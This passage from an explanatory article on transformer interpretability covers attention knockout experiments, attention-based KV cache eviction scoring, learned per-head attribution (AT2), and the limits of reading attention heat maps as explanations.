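Dangal and Shakya also tested whether the decline of attention with distance predicts retrieval. The models read four invented facts and then had to rank the right name above three others. Dangal and Shakya see a mismatch between attention and accuracy when they compare OPT with the smaller LLaMA, but in their results the model that keeps more of its attention is also more accurate. Over 80 tokens, OPT's average attention falls by 82 percent and LLaMA's by 90 percent, and OPT gets 84 percent of the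 answers right against LLaMA's 58.5. Better evidence of a mismatch is that both models did much better at 80 tokens than at 10, although their average attention was much lower at 80. But moving the target fact also changed the spacing between the facts, which may have made the task easier.

### Blocking a link

A more direct test is to close a route and see whether the answer changes. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced a method for this called attention knockout. It sets the scores for chosen links to minus infinity, so that their weights become exactly 0:

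$$s_{ij} \to -\infty \qquad \text{for chosen reading positions } i \text{ and attended positions } j$$

Researchers used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They blocked attention from the last position to the subject, "Beats Music", in every head of several neighbouring layers. They repeated this at different depths in two models, a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation "is owned by", lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and did so in earlier layers. The last position therefore takes in the relation first and the subject afterwards.

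A heat map of the upper layers might highlight "Music", the last token of the subject, but the text never mentions Apple. When Geva and colleagues examined the vector at the last token of a subject, close to half of the 50 words it pointed to most strongly in the upper layers were related to the subject. Early feedforward networks had added most of that information. A head that attends to "Music" can therefore read facts that come from the model's parameters and not from the prompt. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that in models based on Qwen, early attention layers contribute more to adding this information than feedforward networks do.

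Knockout has since become a common tool. *Map the Flow* (2025) applies it to models that answer questions about videos, *VLA-Trace* (2026) applies it to models that control robots, and *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) adapts it to models without attention. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) uses it to find out how spoken information reaches an answer, separately blocking the links from the audio to the answer, from the audio to the written prompt, and from the prompt to the answer. The first block should degrade the answer most if the model uses the audio directly, while the other two should degrade it if the model relies on the prompt.

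Knocking out attention can also correct a wrong answer. *Back to the Question* (2026) examines errors that models make when a prompt contains irrelevant images. It blocks attention to those images and counts how many wrong answers become right, which tests whether that attention was causing the errors.

Blocking a token also increases the attention on the other tokens, because the softmax redistributes the blocked weight, as it does when an attention sink drops out of memory. In the earlier ferry example, "storm" had 23 percent of the attention at "ferry" and "sank" had 62 percent. Blocking "storm" raises the share of "sank" to 81 percent. The output therefore changes both because the head no longer attends to "storm" and because it attends more to every other token.

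Researchers therefore need to block something else for comparison. *Deneb-Vritra* blocks other kinds of links in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) looks for heads that connect a cultural item in a story with the group of people associated with it. It compares the effect of blocking the link between the item and that group with the effect of blocking the item's link to a different group. It also repeats the main experiment 100 times with a random baseline.

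Information can also bypass a blocked attention connection. If an earlier layer copied the subject to another position, the last position can still get it from there. Blocking several layers at once makes this harder but also makes the intervention less precise. If a knockout changes nothing, the blocked connection may have carried nothing useful, or the model may have had another route.

The measured effect also depends on choices unrelated to attention. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) warns that the effect varies with the prompt and the layers blocked. That study divides the change in the answer's log probability by its original value, so a change of 0.1 is a 10 percent effect for a model that starts at −1 and a 100 percent effect for one that starts at −0.1. *Direct or Mediated?* mainly uses questions that the model answers correctly and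 reliably, because disrupting a wrong answer reveals little.

### Deciding which tokens to keep in memory

The cache of stored keys and values grows with the text, so memory-saving methods have to make a working assumption about what attention means. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to give each token an importance score and keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens.

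A well-known method called H2O uses accumulated attention. As *DepthKV* (2026) explains, the score of token $j$ in a text of $N$ tokens is the total attention it has received from later positions:

$$\text{importance}(j) = \sum_{i=j+1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}$$

Adding up the attention each token receives favours early tokens, because more positions can attend to them. In a text of 1,000 tokens, 900 later positions can attend to token 100, but only 100 can attend to token 900. If both received the same average weight, token 100 would score nine times as high. *SelKV* (2026) counts attention only from the latest 32 positions, which largely removes this advantage. It also accounts for the size of the value vectors.

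*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) works out what deleting a token does to a head. If the head's weighted sum of values is $o$, and the token has weight $\alpha_i$ and value $v_i$, rescaling the remaining weights gives

$$\text{change in } o = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

Deleting a token noticeably changes a head's output only if the token has a noticeable weight and its value differs from what the head would output without it. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two mentions of "storm" that have the same value. Each supplies half of the output, but deleting either one leaves the output unchanged because its weight moves to the other.

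*LongFlow* (2026) simplifies the calculation by ignoring the rescaling, which leaves $\alpha_i v_i$, the token's direct contribution. In the example with two mentions of "storm", this shortcut would rate both as important. *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) also distinguishes a token's contribution from the effect of removing it. A method that scores tokens one head at a time can also misjudge their effect on the layer as a whole. *Reformulating KV Cache Eviction Problem for Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) therefore includes the output projection and compares tokens across all heads in a layer.

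Unlike heat maps, these methods also have to select tokens before the model has computed its future queries. A name that no head has attended to for 5,000 tokens may be the answer to the next question.

Dangal and Shakya warn that evicting tokens from the cache based on attention may discard some whose vectors still matter. This can happen when past attention is a poor guide to future attention, or when many small weights add up. But deleting a token that no later head would have given any weight could not change anything, because later positions can read it only through attention. Low attention from every head is therefore stronger evidence that a token is unimportant than high attention is that it matters. A cache method can work well by relying only on low attention to identify unimportant tokens, so its success wouldn't show that heavily attended tokens cause the output.

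### Learning how far to trust each head

Averaging all heads into one heat map gives idle heads the same say as the ones that fetch the answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learn a coefficient for each head. Their method, AT2, scores a part of the input $s$ by

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A^{(\ell,h)}_s$$

where $A^{(\ell,h)}_s$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the head's coefficient.

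Suppose one head gives a relevant sentence an attention weight of 0.6 and an irrelevant one 0.1, while a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Averaging the two heads ranks the irrelevant sentence first, by 0.45 to 0.35. If the heads are instead summed with coefficients of 1 and 0.05, the relevant sentence ranks first, by 0.605 to 0.14.

To fit the coefficients, the researchers hide a random half of the input from the model, measure how the probability of its response changes, and adjust the coefficients until the scores predict these changes. They used 2,000 training examples with 32 of these ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

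Two tests measured the quality of AT2's scores. The first was how much the response's probability fell when the five highest-scoring parts of the text were removed, and the second was how well the scores predicted the effects of removing random combinations of parts. In both tests, AT2 did about as well as methods that run many new ablations for every response, and it beat both gradients and plain averages of attention. Its advantage over averaging was largest in Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention was a poor guide. In one example, the model wrote that a kicker's shortest field goal was 21 yards. AT2 gave high scores to the related numbers in the text, while average attention gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

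Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions also worked about as well as those trained on the task at hand. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to remove unimportant passages from the input, the model answered questions about the remaining passages better.

This is the best evidence here that attention weights contain information about what influences an output. It doesn't justify treating an ordinary heat map as an explanation, because the weights became reliable only after thousands of ablations had shown which heads' weights were informative. AT2 also gives each head one fixed coefficient, although some heads do different things in different texts. And because it adds up separate scores, it can't properly represent redundancy, such as when two sentences both report that a storm sank the ferry.

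### What a heat map supports

A model completes the earlier text "the storm sank the ferry. Investigators asked what sank the ferry. It was the" with "storm". In the mechanism described at the beginning, a previous-token head copies information about "storm" to the position of "sank", and a later head reads it there. A heat map of the later head's attention would highlight "sank". Someone who took the map as an explanation would conclude that the model relied on the verb.

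Blocking the link from the final "the" to the first "sank" would test whether the model uses this route. If the probability of "storm" falls much more than it does when we block a comparable link in the same layers, the model uses the route. If the probability hardly changes, the head may have contributed nothing, or another head may have taken the information directly from "storm". To test what information the route carries, we could replace the vector at "sank" with one from a sentence in which a wave sank the ferry. If the model then answers "wave", the position was supplying the cause of the accident and not just the verb. Without such tests, a high weight on "sank" shows that information from that position was available, but not that the model used it to produce the answer.
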